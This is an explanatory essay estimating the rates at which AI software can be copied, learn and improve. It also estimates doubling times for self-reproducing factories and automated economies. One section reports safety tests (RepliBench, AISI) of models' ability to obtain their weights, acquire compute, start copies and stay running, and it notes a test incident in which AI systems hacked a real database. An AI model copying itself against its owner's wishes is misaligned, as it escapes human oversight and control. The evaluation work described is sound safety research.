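# Machines that reproduce and learn faster than humans, and what limits their self-improvement

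## What has to be estimated, and the human baseline

In the mid-twentieth century, the mathematician John von Neumann proved that a machine can in principle build a working copy of itself. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design still better ones. Neither argument establishes how fast this would happen. Both are consistent with a process that takes four months or four centuries, and those timescales call for very different preparations.

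Today these systems are mostly artificial intelligence (AI) models, which are software, together with the chips, power stations and factories they depend on. Three rates matter: how fast a system makes more of itself (replication), how fast one system gains knowledge or skill from examples and experience (learning), and how fast new systems surpass earlier ones (improvement).

People often confuse how fast AI can be copied, how fast it can learn, and how fast it can improve itself. A computer can copy a program in minutes, but that does not mean AI could far outpace us in minutes, because copying adds labour without adding knowledge. Ten thousand copies of a mediocre chess program still play mediocre chess. Similarly, a program that masters a game in an afternoon is no better at writing its own successor as a result.

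Replication and learning are easy to confuse because producing another competent human adult always requires both. Every child starts without language or arithmetic and has to learn them. A copy of a piece of software already has everything the original learned, so its developer pays for the learning once and for the copying each time. Most of the surprising numbers in this subject follow from that difference.

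### What an AI system consists of

A model is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which store what the model has learned. A language model handles text in tokens, which are fragments that average about three quarters of an English word.

Training sets the weights. In the basic procedure, the program predicts the next token in a passage of text, and the weights are adjusted slightly to bring the prediction closer to the token that actually follows. This is repeated over an enormous body of text. Developers usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the program attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens behaviour that scored well. Inference is running the trained model with its weights fixed. Each running copy is an instance, and developers can run as many instances of one set of weights as their hardware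 allows.

Compute is the amount of calculation that training or inference uses. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Both training and inference run on accelerators, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), which are chips that can do a great many of these operations at the same time.

Estimating rates requires a specific system. The example used here has one trillion parameters and uses 50 billion of them for each token. At one byte per parameter, it takes up one terabyte of storage. Its owner has 100,000 accelerators.

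Its size is close to that of Mistral Large 4, a model that the French company Mistral previewed in October 2026. Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active, meaning they are used to process a given token. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, gives 49 billion instead. Both are right, because the higher figure includes the embedding and output layers, which convert tokens into numbers and back (Maier, 2026, *Le Chonk on the Scales*). So few parameters are active because Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through only 4 of 128 blocks of weights, plus one block that all tokens share.

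Compute per token depends on the number of active parameters. Each requires about one multiplication and one addition per token, so the example system needs around 2 × 50 billion = 100 billion FLOP to process a token (somewhat more for very long texts). Storage and copying depend on total parameters, because all one trillion must be present even though only some are used for a given token. Confusing the two counts makes an estimate for this system wrong by a factor of twenty.

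The figure of 100,000 accelerators is an assumption that represents a developer with far more hardware than Mistral used for Large 4, and nothing about that model supports it. Mistral trained Large 4 over roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia GPUs according to Franzen, or 3,800 according to Maier. For an owner with 4,000 chips, any quantity proportional to the number of chips, such as how many instances can run at once, would be 25 times smaller, while quantities that depend on sequential steps may hardly change.

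Large 4 also shows how much the three rates can differ within one product. Learning took about two months. Replication became trivial on 29 October, when Mistral published the weights, because any organisation with suitable hardware could then download its own copy without doing any training. Mistral reports that three more weeks of reinforcement learning after the preview improved the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, from 28% to 41%. That is only one benchmark, and the 28% is the company's own measurement. The announcement credits the gain to Mistral's continued training and to feedback from users, so the model did not improve itself in any strong sense.

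### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size follows

N(t) = N₀ e^(gt),

where N₀ is the starting amount, t is time and g is the continuous growth rate. To find the doubling time T, set N(T) equal to 2N₀. Then e^(gT) = 2, and so

T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g.

At a continuous 10% a year, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.10, or 6.9 years.

In the formula, g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. The usual mistake is to use the yearly percentage increase instead. If a quantity triples every year, it grows by 200%, and setting g = 2 gives a doubling time of 4.2 months. The correct value is ln 3, or 1.10, which gives 7.6 months. At a few per cent a year the two methods nearly agree, so economists can ignore the difference, but at the growth rates people report for AI, they give very different doubling times.

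Doubling times also need a quantity that can keep doubling, such as instances, chips or FLOP. A benchmark score is unsuitable because it stops at 100%. Extending the Terminal-Bench gain in a straight line, at 13 points every three weeks, would put Large 4 at a perfect score within fourteen weeks and above 100% after that.

The formula also assumes that g is constant. With a doubling time of one year, a quantity would grow about 125 million-fold in one human generation, but nearly anything physical would hit a limit long before then. Much of the work of estimating goes into identifying that limit. The argument over self-improvement is about the opposite possibility, that g rises as the systems get better.

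### The human baseline

*Human generation times across the past 250,000 years* (Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues, 2023) uses whole-genome data to estimate that the average human generation over that period was 26.9 years, with fathers averaging 30.7 and mothers 23.2. The mix of new mutations that parents pass on changes with their age, so researchers can use the mutations in living people's DNA to estimate how old their ancestors were when they had children.

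How fast a population doubles depends on how many children each couple raises as well as on the length of a generation, though comparisons between people and machines often overlook this. If every couple raises two children who survive to have children of their own, the population never doubles, however short the generations. With four such children, it doubles every generation, or 26.9 years, growing about 2.6% a year. With three, it grows by half each generation and takes 46 years to double. Similarly, to estimate how fast machines multiply, we need to know how many copies each machine builds and how many break, as well as how long each copy takes to build.

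Upbringing takes about 18 years by the ordinary convention. A researcher then adds university and usually a doctorate, and starts independent work somewhere in the later twenties. That last figure is a rough one and varies by field and country, but it means that producing a scientist from nothing takes about as long as a generation. (A country in a hurry can retrain adults it already has, which is quicker, but only until it runs out of willing adults.)

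A career after that comes to about 80,000 hours, which Penguin's careers guide *80,000 Hours* calculates as 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. An AI instance running day and night reaches that total in a little over nine years, and 110 instances together reach it in a month. This compares only hours. An hour of a model's running time may be worth far more or far less than an hour of a person's, depending on the task, and a month of 110 instances in parallel can't replace forty years in which each year's work builds on the last.

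*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300. The estimate was 260 for fiction and 183 for reading aloud. Many people still quote 300 words a minute, and some of the older, higher numbers came from short tests on very easy text. One test that used primary-school text and lasted under two minutes gave 309 words a minute, while a ten-minute test of the same design with college-level paragraphs gave 212. Claims of reading more than 1,000 words a minute are wrong because comprehension collapses at that speed.

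Brysbaert finds no evidence for separate reading "gears" beyond the difference between reading a text and scanning it. This counts against the psychologist Ronald Carver's proposal that people read at 200 words a minute to learn and 138 to memorise. So 238 words a minute is the number to use, though it is probably too high for a hard textbook. That is about five tokens a second. Someone who did nothing but read for all 80,000 hours of a career would get through 1.1 billion words, or 1.5 billion tokens.

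Speech carries about 39 bits a second. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a 5-bit syllable is equivalent to a choice among 32 equally likely options. In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) found nearly the same rate across languages spoken at very different speeds. According to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019), a summary by the French national research agency CNRS, they recorded ten native speakers in each of 17 languages reading 15 short texts aloud, then multiplied the syllables per second by the average information in a syllable, which ranges from 5 to 8 bits. Languages with less information per syllable are spoken faster, at nearly 8 syllables a second, compared with about 5 for those with more, so their information rates are nearly the same.

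At 39 bits a second, a person talking without a pause would need about 6,500 years to convey one terabyte, the size of the example system's weights. This figure doesn't measure how long it would take to teach what the system knows, because a bit of storage is not a bit of knowledge and the weights may hold a lot of redundancy. But it does show how different copying a trained model is from anything people can do for one another, since people can pass on skills only through a very narrow channel.

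How narrow the channel is depends on what one counts, and estimates can be wrong by many orders of magnitude. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts a person's overall information throughput at about 10 bits a second, while the senses take in about a billion. That is lower than the 39 bits a second for speech, but the two figures needn't conflict, because Coupé and colleagues scored each syllable by how hard it is to predict from the one before. A listener who also knows the topic and the speaker would predict much better, so each syllable would give them much less new information.

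People retain even less. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimate that an English-speaking adult has learned about 12.5 million bits about the language, mostly the meanings of words and very little grammar. Over 18 years that is nearly 2,000 bits a day, which speech at 39 bits a second conveys in less than a minute. A fair comparison between people and machines measures both at the same stage, either what they take in or what they retain. Comparing a data centre's network connection with those 2,000 bits a day favours machines, while citing the billion bits a second that arrive through the senses favours people.

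### The order of the estimate

Given a baseline and an example system, the estimate takes nine steps, done in order because each produces a number or a limit that later steps need.

1. Copying software comes first because it is the quickest form of replication. The size of the weights and the speed of the network give the time per copy, and the stock of accelerators gives the number of instances that can run.
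2. Once every chip is busy, multiplying further means making more chips, power plants and factories. The doubling time of machines that build machines then takes over from the copying time, and it is far longer.
3. Learning speed needs its own comparison with people, per example and per hour, since a system can be quick by the clock and still need vastly more material.
4. Physics sets ceilings on computing and learning that no design can pass. They catch any extrapolation that has run into the impossible.
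5. Training runs take time, and a developer that retrains from scratch can't bring out new generations faster than its runs finish. This turns a learning speed into a limit on improvement.
6. Cost decides how much of what is technically possible anyone will pay for, so the price of machine labour has to go next to the price of human labour.
7. The feedback loop is the centre of the dispute. If AI systems do AI research, the outcome turns on the return to research: how much algorithmic efficiency (the inverse of the training compute needed for a given capability) grows for each one per cent of growth in research effort. A high enough return makes progress speed up, and a low one lets it die away.
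8. Bottlenecks then correct that result, usually downwards. A million automated researchers may still have to queue for the same chips to run their experiments on.
9. Measurements come last, up to December 2026. Data on how much AI already speeds up AI research can show which of the assumptions made along the way were badly off.

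## How to estimate how fast AI software can multiply

Copying a trained model means copying a large file. The example system's weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and a fast data-centre link carries 100 billion bits a second, so one copy takes

8 × 10¹² / 10¹¹ = 80 seconds.

Even over a connection a hundred times slower, the transfer takes a little over two hours and costs almost nothing.

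To run a stored copy of the model, its owner has to load the weights into accelerator memory, and one accelerator holds far less than a terabyte. SemiAnalysis' hardware comparison *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 80 gigabytes for Nvidia's H100 and 180 for the newer B200. One instance therefore needs at least 13 H100s. Sixteen is more practical, because servers usually hold eight chips each and the model needs some working memory besides its weights. If the example fleet consists of H100s, it has room for 100,000 / 16 = 6,250 instances.

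Suppose one instance is running and the rest of the fleet is empty. The first instance sends its weights to a second group of 16 chips, then each sends them to another group, and so on, doubling the number of instances each round. Twelve rounds give 4,096 instances and a thirteenth would give 8,192, so the fleet fills up during the thirteenth round, after about 17 minutes. If one machine did all the sending, it would take nearly six days. The copying can finish in little more than the time of one transfer if machines pass on pieces of the file before they have received all of it. In every case, loading the weights and starting the software adds some minutes.

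This population doubles every 80 seconds, but only for 17 minutes. If it kept doubling at that rate for an hour, there would be 35 trillion instances, which would need more than 500 trillion accelerators. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, cite an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the world's data centres hold about 20 million AI chips. Even if all of those chips were available and as good as an H100, the copies would fill them within 28 minutes. You can use copying time to estimate how quickly software can spread over existing hardware, but it is almost no help in estimating population growth after that.

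### How much work a full fleet does

Tokens per second is a better measure of labour than the number of instances, because one instance can work on many tasks at once.

The simplest estimate counts only arithmetic operations. If each chip delivers 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half an H100's peak for 8-bit numbers, the fleet performs 10²⁰ operations a second. At 10¹¹ operations per token, it produces a billion tokens a second.

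This is much too high, because the chips spend most of their time waiting for data. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the one before it, so the chips have to move the weights from memory to the multiplying circuits for every token. The speed at which they can do this, called memory bandwidth, is 3.35 terabytes a second for an H100. Sixteen H100s have a combined bandwidth of 53.6 terabytes a second, so reading the weights once takes 19 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.006 milliseconds. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* describes a similar case, in which a 1.6-terabyte model runs on 20 H100s. The arithmetic takes 0.05 milliseconds and reading the weights takes about 27.

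(A mixture-of-experts model working on a single task can skip the blocks of weights it isn't using. With a hundred or so tasks in progress, though, some task needs nearly every block at each step, and the saving disappears.)

The remedy is batching, which means reading the weights once and using them to write the next token of many tasks. The size of the batch is limited by the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that each task needs for all its text so far. The cache takes up memory, and the chips have to read it again for every new token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that 8,000 tokens of text take up about 280 megabytes of cache in Kimi K2.6, an open model with one trillion parameters. A 16-chip instance of the example system has 1,280 gigabytes of memory and uses 1,000 for weights. If its cache is like Kimi's, the remaining 280 gigabytes have room for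 1,000 tasks with 8,000 tokens each, but for only 62 tasks with 128,000 tokens each.

With its memory full, the instance has to read 1.28 terabytes at every step. At the chips' rated bandwidth, this takes 24 milliseconds and gives each task 42 tokens a second. But when Epoch AI fitted its model of inference to 111 benchmark runs, it found that chips achieved only about 30% of their rated bandwidth, a figure that also reflects the time they spend communicating with one another. That leaves about 13 tokens a second for each task. Multiplying by the number of tasks per instance and by 6,250 instances, and counting each 5 tokens a second as one worker, gives the totals below.

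| Text in hand per task | Tasks per instance | Fleet's tokens per second | Human-speed workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 1,000 | 79 million | 16 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 320 | 25 million | 5 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 62 | 5 million | 1 million |

So memory cuts the billion tokens a second by a factor of 13 to 200. The amount of text each task keeps in memory matters more than anything else in the calculation, and people who quote a single number of "copies" rarely mention it. Epoch AI takes 25,000 tokens as typical of a coding agent's request and notes that long coding sessions reach several hundred thousand. The figure in the last row may still be too high, since it assumes that the chips can process each task's input in their otherwise idle time, and very long inputs may need more time than that.

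Newer chips produce tokens faster. Epoch estimated that the 3.4 million top-end Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion tokens a second from Kimi K2.6 at the shortest of these lengths and 500 million at the longest. For 100,000 chips, that is 590 million and 15 million, or three to seven times the H100 fleet's output. The newer chips have more than twice the memory and bandwidth. Epoch also assumes that the weights are stored at half a byte per parameter and that a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check, which it estimates raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

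### From tokens to workers

The rate of 5 tokens a second comes from the human baseline's reading speed of 238 words a minute. *Why we need more compute for inference* starts from 250 words a minute and rounds the result to 6 tokens a second, which makes little difference. The choice to compare human reading with the fleet's output matters far more. The usual justification is that current models write out their reasoning, so their output is closer to thought than to finished prose, and people probably think at about the speed they read. Using a typing speed of 40 words a minute instead gives about 0.9 tokens a second and nearly six times as many workers.

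The fleet also runs for all 8,766 hours of the year, while an employee works about 2,000, so one million AI workers running at human speed work as many hours as about 4.4 million employees.

At 5 tokens a second for each worker, the Nvidia chips in Epoch's estimate were equivalent to between 100 million and 4 billion human-speed workers by the end of 2025. The world economy has since shown no sign of gaining even 100 million workers. Some of that capacity was idle or not yet installed, and some was training models, but the main reason is surely that a token from a model is often worth much less than the equivalent amount of a competent person's attention. Anyone who estimates "millions of workers" should therefore also say which tasks the model can finish unsupervised.

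### Growth after the fleet is full

Once every chip is busy, the population can grow only if the owner gets more chips or gets more out of each one. In the most widely quoted estimate, Epoch AI finds that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. Epoch fitted this trend to the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, so it describes additions to the stock, and chips start working somewhat after they are sold.

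The distinction hardly matters when growth is steady, because the stock ends up growing at the same rate as the additions. But growth has slowed. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. The stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. It kept growing faster than the additions for a while because the 2023 surge had left it small relative to new sales.

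Memory, which often limits inference, has grown faster. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* combines memory, arithmetic and the links between chips into one index of how many agents the world's chips could serve.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power sold per quarter, since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months |
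| Computing power sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Total memory bandwidth, since 2022 | 4.1× | 6 months |
| Peak 8-bit computing power, year to mid-2026 | 2.6× | 9 months |
| Capacity to run agents, year to mid-2026 | 4.6× | 5½ months |

The last row comes closest to a growth rate for the population of running models, but extrapolating it would be a mistake. As *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of the same analysis, explains, most of the gap between 4.6 and 2.6 came from Nvidia's switch to its Blackwell generation. On Epoch's index, a top Blackwell chip can serve eight times as many agents as an H200, but the next generation multiplies that by only about 2.2. The index also measures potential, and when Epoch checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the throughput was about half what the index implied.

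A growth factor of 2.5 to 3.4 a year seems reasonable for a forecast from late 2026. Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size to grow at the upper rate. An owner of 6,250 instances who kept pace would have between 15,600 and 21,250 a year later.

A single developer's computing power can grow faster than the world average if it takes a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's fleet at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Allowing for better chips, its computing power grew about fourfold a year. This pace can't last indefinitely, because a developer's share can't exceed 100%, and the total supply depends on factories and power plants that take years to build.

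Greater efficiency can also increase the number of instances without new hardware. Storing each parameter in half a byte, as Epoch assumes for Kimi, shrinks the example system to 500 gigabytes. It then fits on eight H100s, and the fleet holds 12,500 instances. An owner can shrink the parameters this way only once or twice before the model gets noticeably worse. Developing smaller models that match larger ones can sustain growth for longer, but someone has to do the research and train them.

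Most of these chips are also already in use. Epoch's proxies suggest that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as supply, so a developer that used all its chips to run copies for itself would have to turn away customers. Whether it would want to do that depends on how much it costs to run a copy for an hour and how much the copy's work is worth.

### A forecast from 2023

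In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt made much the same calculation for a hypothetical model of 2030. He expected it to process words 5 times as fast as a person (range 0.5 to 20), and thought its owner could raise that to 125 times by paying 5 times as much for each operation. He also estimated that the organisation that trained it would have enough compute for copies of it to do 1.8 million years of work at human speed (range 0.4 to 10 million).

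*How much is 1.8 million years of work?* points out that the overall speed of AI copies learning in parallel is their number multiplied by the speed of each. If 1.8 million copies each ran at 5 times human speed, they would do 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months, the same pace as nine million people working at once.

Models reached that speed early. Spot checks by Epoch AI in spring 2026 found that leading models produced roughly 30 to 60 tokens a second for each user, which is 6 to 12 times the human reading rate. None came close to 625 tokens a second, or 125 times the human rate, but these were ordinary services, and Steinhardt was describing what a developer could get by paying more.

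The volume also seems to have arrived early. Nine million human-speed workers is within the range for the example fleet, and Epoch AI dates the first single site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s to September 2024. The record for a single site has doubled about every seven months since. This comparison is rougher than the one for speed, because the largest commercial models are probably bigger than the example system, so fewer copies would run on the same chips.

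Steinhardt named autonomy as a main bottleneck and predicted that in machine-learning research the model would run experiments by itself while people gave direction and judged the results. In mathematics, where a computer can check the work, he expected it to outcompete most professionals. Evidence from 2026 is consistent with AI having become part of research without taking it over. Epoch AI found that authors acknowledged using AI in 25% of mathematics preprints in August, up from 4% in April, and credited it with a substantial contribution to the research in 6%. Authors choose what to acknowledge, so the true shares may be higher. Steinhardt's forecast of speed and copies has held up very well, but that forecast alone would have revealed little about what the copies could do.

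### Copying without permission

Everything so far assumes an owner who wants the copies and supplies the chips. Whether a model could spread by itself, against its owner's wishes, depends on security and skill, and very little on the 80-second figure.

The most systematic study of whether AI models can copy themselves comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) splits the problem into four abilities: obtaining money and computing resources, obtaining the model's weights, starting a copy on new hardware, and keeping it running. The researchers tested five models on 20 families of tasks. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 families, and on the hardest versions of 9. The researchers concluded that none of the five was a credible threat at the time. Identity checks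 often stopped the models, and the copies they set up did not run reliably for long.

Those scores count a task as a success if any one of ten attempts works, so a model that fails 14 of every 15 attempts would still score about 50%. This method is right if failed attempts go unnoticed, but much too generous if the first failure raises an alarm.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that the success rate on its replication tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. The 60% is not the probability that a model could escape and multiply, because the tests took place in controlled environments and measured the abilities separately, without a defender trying to stop the whole attempt. A model with an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages would pass them all about 13% of the time, though real stages aren't independent and a model that can retry would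 do better. The institute reported that no model had tried to replicate spontaneously and judged that an attempt would be unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

The gap between tests and real conditions has since narrowed somewhat. Satariano and colleagues mention a 2026 incident in which two AI systems hacked into a real company's database while being tested. Breaking into a computer is only one part of replication.

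Hardware would limit the copying of an escaped system sooner than it limits authorised copying. Each copy of the example system needs 16 accelerators, and these would belong to someone who is paying for them and would probably notice if they stopped running their usual work. The population would grow only as fast as the copies could obtain and keep such hardware, and none of these tests measured that rate. Smaller models need fewer chips and could hide more easily, but they would also be less capable.

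Guarding a model's weights helps only if they are secret. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so one of the four abilities is unnecessary for those models. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight models were only six or seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability.

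## How to estimate the doubling time of machines that build machines

Once copies of a model are running on all the available chips, further growth requires more chips, along with the factories that make them and the power stations that power them. The speed of that growth depends on how long a collection of machines takes to build another collection like itself.

### Von Neumann's construction

Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine has four parts. A constructor builds whatever a description specifies, a copier duplicates descriptions, and a controller runs the two in the right order. The fourth part is a description of the other three. The machine reproduces in three steps:

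1. The controller starts the constructor, which reads the description and builds a new constructor, copier and controller out of parts from its surroundings.
2. The controller starts the copier, which duplicates the description symbol by symbol without acting on it.
3. The controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches it on.

The description only has to cover the machinery, because the second step copies the description itself, whatever it contains. This answers the old argument that self-replication is impossible because a machine's complete description of itself would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever. Von Neumann worked this out before anyone knew the structure of DNA. Living cells do the same thing when they translate genes to build proteins and separately copy the DNA.

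Von Neumann first described a self-reproducing machine informally. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes this machine as moving about in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks whether its memory tape calls for that part, throws it back if not, and joins the right ones together. To make the argument rigorous, von Neumann moved to a grid of squares, each of which is in one of 29 states and changes state according to the states of its neighbours. He proved that a pattern on this grid could build a copy of itself.

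The proof doesn't specify how long a step takes. Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first full implementation in 1995, on a slightly different grid with 32 states. One reproduction takes 63 billion steps. A computer doing 1,000 steps a second would need two years, but with a better simulation method an ordinary desktop now finishes in a few minutes. The machine's logic is the same in both cases, so it can't determine the speed.

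### Closure

Von Neumann's machine doesn't have to make its parts, which are fairly advanced. Freitas and Gilbreath give the extreme example of a robot that only has to insert a fuse into a second, otherwise complete robot. It could "reproduce" in seconds, but whoever built the second robot did nearly all the work.

Closure is the share of its own needs that a self-reproducing system can supply. Its three components are matter (materials and finished parts), energy (power), and information (instructions and control). A system can have high closure in one and low closure in another. A lathe can make few of its own parts, but a workshop with about a dozen different machine tools can make nearly all the parts of every tool in it. The workshop's closure in matter is close to 100%, but its closure in information is close to zero because people have to direct the cutting and assemble the parts.

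Every physical replicator built so far has low closure in at least one respect. A RepRap, a 3D printer with an open design, prints many of its own plastic parts, but its owner buys the motors, electronics and metal rods and assembles the machine. In 2005, Hod Lipson's group at Cornell University demonstrated a tower of four robotic cubes that assembled a second tower in about two and a half minutes, but people supplied the cubes, including their motors and circuits. That assembly time can't serve as a doubling time, because the population could grow only as fast as someone manufactured cubes.

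A small gap in closure is enough to cause this. Suppose a 100-ton factory builds a copy of itself every year and makes 96% of the copy by weight. The other 4 tons are chips and other parts from an outside supplier, who can deliver 40 tons a year. The factories double for four years, from 1 to 16. In the fifth year they would need 64 tons of imported parts, but they get 40, enough for ten new factories. From then on they add ten a year however productive they are, and by the end of the tenth year there are 76 instead of 1,024. If the supplier's output also grows, the factories end up growing at the supplier's rate or their own, whichever is lower.

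A doubling time is meaningful only if it covers everything the system needs. The example system's fleet of accelerators makes none of its own hardware, so it has almost no closure in matter.

### NASA's lunar factory

In 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education ran a ten-week summer study that produced the best-known attempt to design a replicator with full closure. The team proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon. Its robots would mine lunar soil, and chemical plants would separate the soil into useful elements. Other sections would make parts by casting and machining, then assemble them to expand the factory, all under a roof of solar cells.

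*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains where the numbers came from. The seed would start with 1.7 megawatts of power and a diameter of 120 meters. It would reproduce in one year, so ten years of copying would multiply it about a thousandfold and bring its power to around 2 gigawatts. The team chose a seed mass of 100 tons because NASA could plausibly land that much, because many subsystems scaled badly below that size, and because earlier studies had used similar figures. It assumed the one-year replication time on similar grounds, so the study is not evidence that a factory could double every year, though people sometimes cite it that way.

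Another proposal from the same year shows how widely estimates could vary. The Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) outlines a 37-ton lunar installation that would reproduce its main machinery in 90 days. Over ten years, doubling every 90 days gives a factor of 1.6 trillion, while NASA's one-year doubling time gives a factor of 1,000. The 90-day figure had some support from earlier work, which found that a lunar chemical plant could process 40 times its own mass a year. At that rate, a six-ton plant would process 60 tons in three months, enough to supply the construction of a second installation. Chemistry is therefore unlikely to be the limit, but it remains unclear whether a machine shop could turn the feedstock into finished machines, including another machine shop, in the same three months.

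Freitas and Merkle report that earlier studies had assumed at most 90–96% closure in materials, while the NASA study aimed for 100% in materials, parts and energy. It accepted less than 100% in information because people on Earth could operate the factory remotely. The NASA team listed the chemical elements each subsystem would need and redesigned the subsystems to avoid exotic elements. Their design also included a chip plant with an estimated mass of 7 tons and a power draw of 20 kilowatts.

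That estimate is now the most out of date. A single lithography machine for today's most advanced chips weighs more than the entire 100-ton seed, and a chip plant needs many other machines. A modern version of the design would have to use much cruder chips, import advanced ones, or start from a far bigger seed. In 1980, *Self-replicating systems*, by Vontiesenhausen and Darbro at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, laid out a 20-year programme of development and demonstration. More than four decades later, nobody has built a factory that reproduces itself from raw materials.

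### Why bacteria are a poor guide

The bacterium *E. coli* can divide about every 20 minutes in good conditions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, cites a faster bacterium, *Vibrio natriegens*, which doubles in under ten minutes, and a larger organism, the floating plant duckweed, which doubles its mass in under 48 hours. The paper suggests that if people could build useful robots that reproduce as fast as fruit flies, industry might expand at a similar pace.

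This is fine as a conditional statement. Organisms reproduce fast with very high closure, so physics allows it. The usual mistake is to drop the condition and apply a bacterial doubling time to factories. A 100-ton factory that doubled every 20 minutes would outweigh the Earth in 22 hours.

Bacteria reproduce quickly partly because they're tiny. Materials only have to drift a thousandth of a millimetre to reach every part of the cell, and the cell builds itself from dissolved nutrients that are already close to what it needs. A factory has to crush rock, smelt metal, move both over long distances and make thousands of different parts, many of which need their own specialised machines. Organisms that start from air, water and sunlight are slower than bacteria (the fastest algae take a couple of hours to double), and algae can't power a grid or support heavy machinery. A technology that combined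 biological speed with industrial usefulness would change the estimate completely, but we would need an actual design to estimate its doubling time.

Some people have looked to thermodynamics for a universal speed limit. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, derived a minimum amount of heat that a self-replicator must give off, depending on its growth rate, internal entropy and durability. The physicist's result, which appeared in a journal in 2013, is usually written

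Δs ≥ ln(g/d),

where Δs is the total entropy produced per copy, in units of Boltzmann's constant, g is the rate at which each replicator copies itself and d is the rate at which each one decays back into its ingredients. Roughly, the more firmly a process runs forwards rather than backwards, the more entropy it has to produce.

Even if this is right, it doesn't help estimate doubling times, because the growth rate appears inside a logarithm. For a given decay rate, copying a million times faster raises the minimum by only 14 units. At room temperature that is about 6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per copy, which is negligible for a bacterium, let alone a factory.

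England's bound may also be wrong. *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024) argues that no bound of this form can apply to self-replicators. Copying turns one replicator into two, so the exact reverse must start with two and leave one. England's inequality instead treats the reverse as something that happens to each replicator separately at a fixed rate. The 2024 paper argues that a replicator that both grew and decayed in that way would violate the laws of thermodynamics. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (Ruelle, 2015) rederived the more basic relation between heat and reversibility by a different route and found it sound. The two papers are compatible because the 2024 paper disputes the step from that relation to growth rates.

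### The doubling time of an automated economy

No workshop or factory comes close to full closure, but the world economy as a whole does, if its workers count as part of it. Replace the workers with machines and the economy becomes a self-reproducing machine in the relevant sense. Its growth rate is

growth = reinvested share × output per unit of capital − depreciation.

Suppose the economy reinvests half of its output, each dollar's worth of machines and buildings produces 50 cents of output a year, and 5% of this capital wears out each year. The capital stock then grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.20 a year, and its doubling time is 0.693 / 0.20, or about 3.5 years.

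| Case | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Half of output reinvested | 0.20 | 3.5 years |
| One fifth reinvested | 0.05 | 14 years |
| Everything reinvested | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
| Half reinvested, machines running twice the hours | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
| The same, with machines wearing out twice as fast | 0.40 | 1.7 years |

The formula would be badly wrong for a present-day economy that tried to grow rapidly by saving more. A second factory adds little if nobody is available to work in it, so output per unit of capital falls as capital accumulates. With full automation, that ratio can stay constant because the economy can manufacture the workers too.

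*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* starts from a single robot instead. A humanoid that costs $100,000 and does a person's work could return 200% a year, paying for itself in about six months. If the owner continuously reinvested the earnings in new robots, the number of robots would double every 4.2 months, or every 7.6 months if the owner reinvested only once a year. The Forethought paper treats a doubling time of months as a soft lower bound on growth, since outside investors would add money too.

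But that return depends on human wages, which more robots would push down, and on robots having the steel, electricity and machine tools they need to build more robots. An economy can therefore take much longer to double than a robot takes to pay for itself. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, while the economy containing those robots would take about a year to double.

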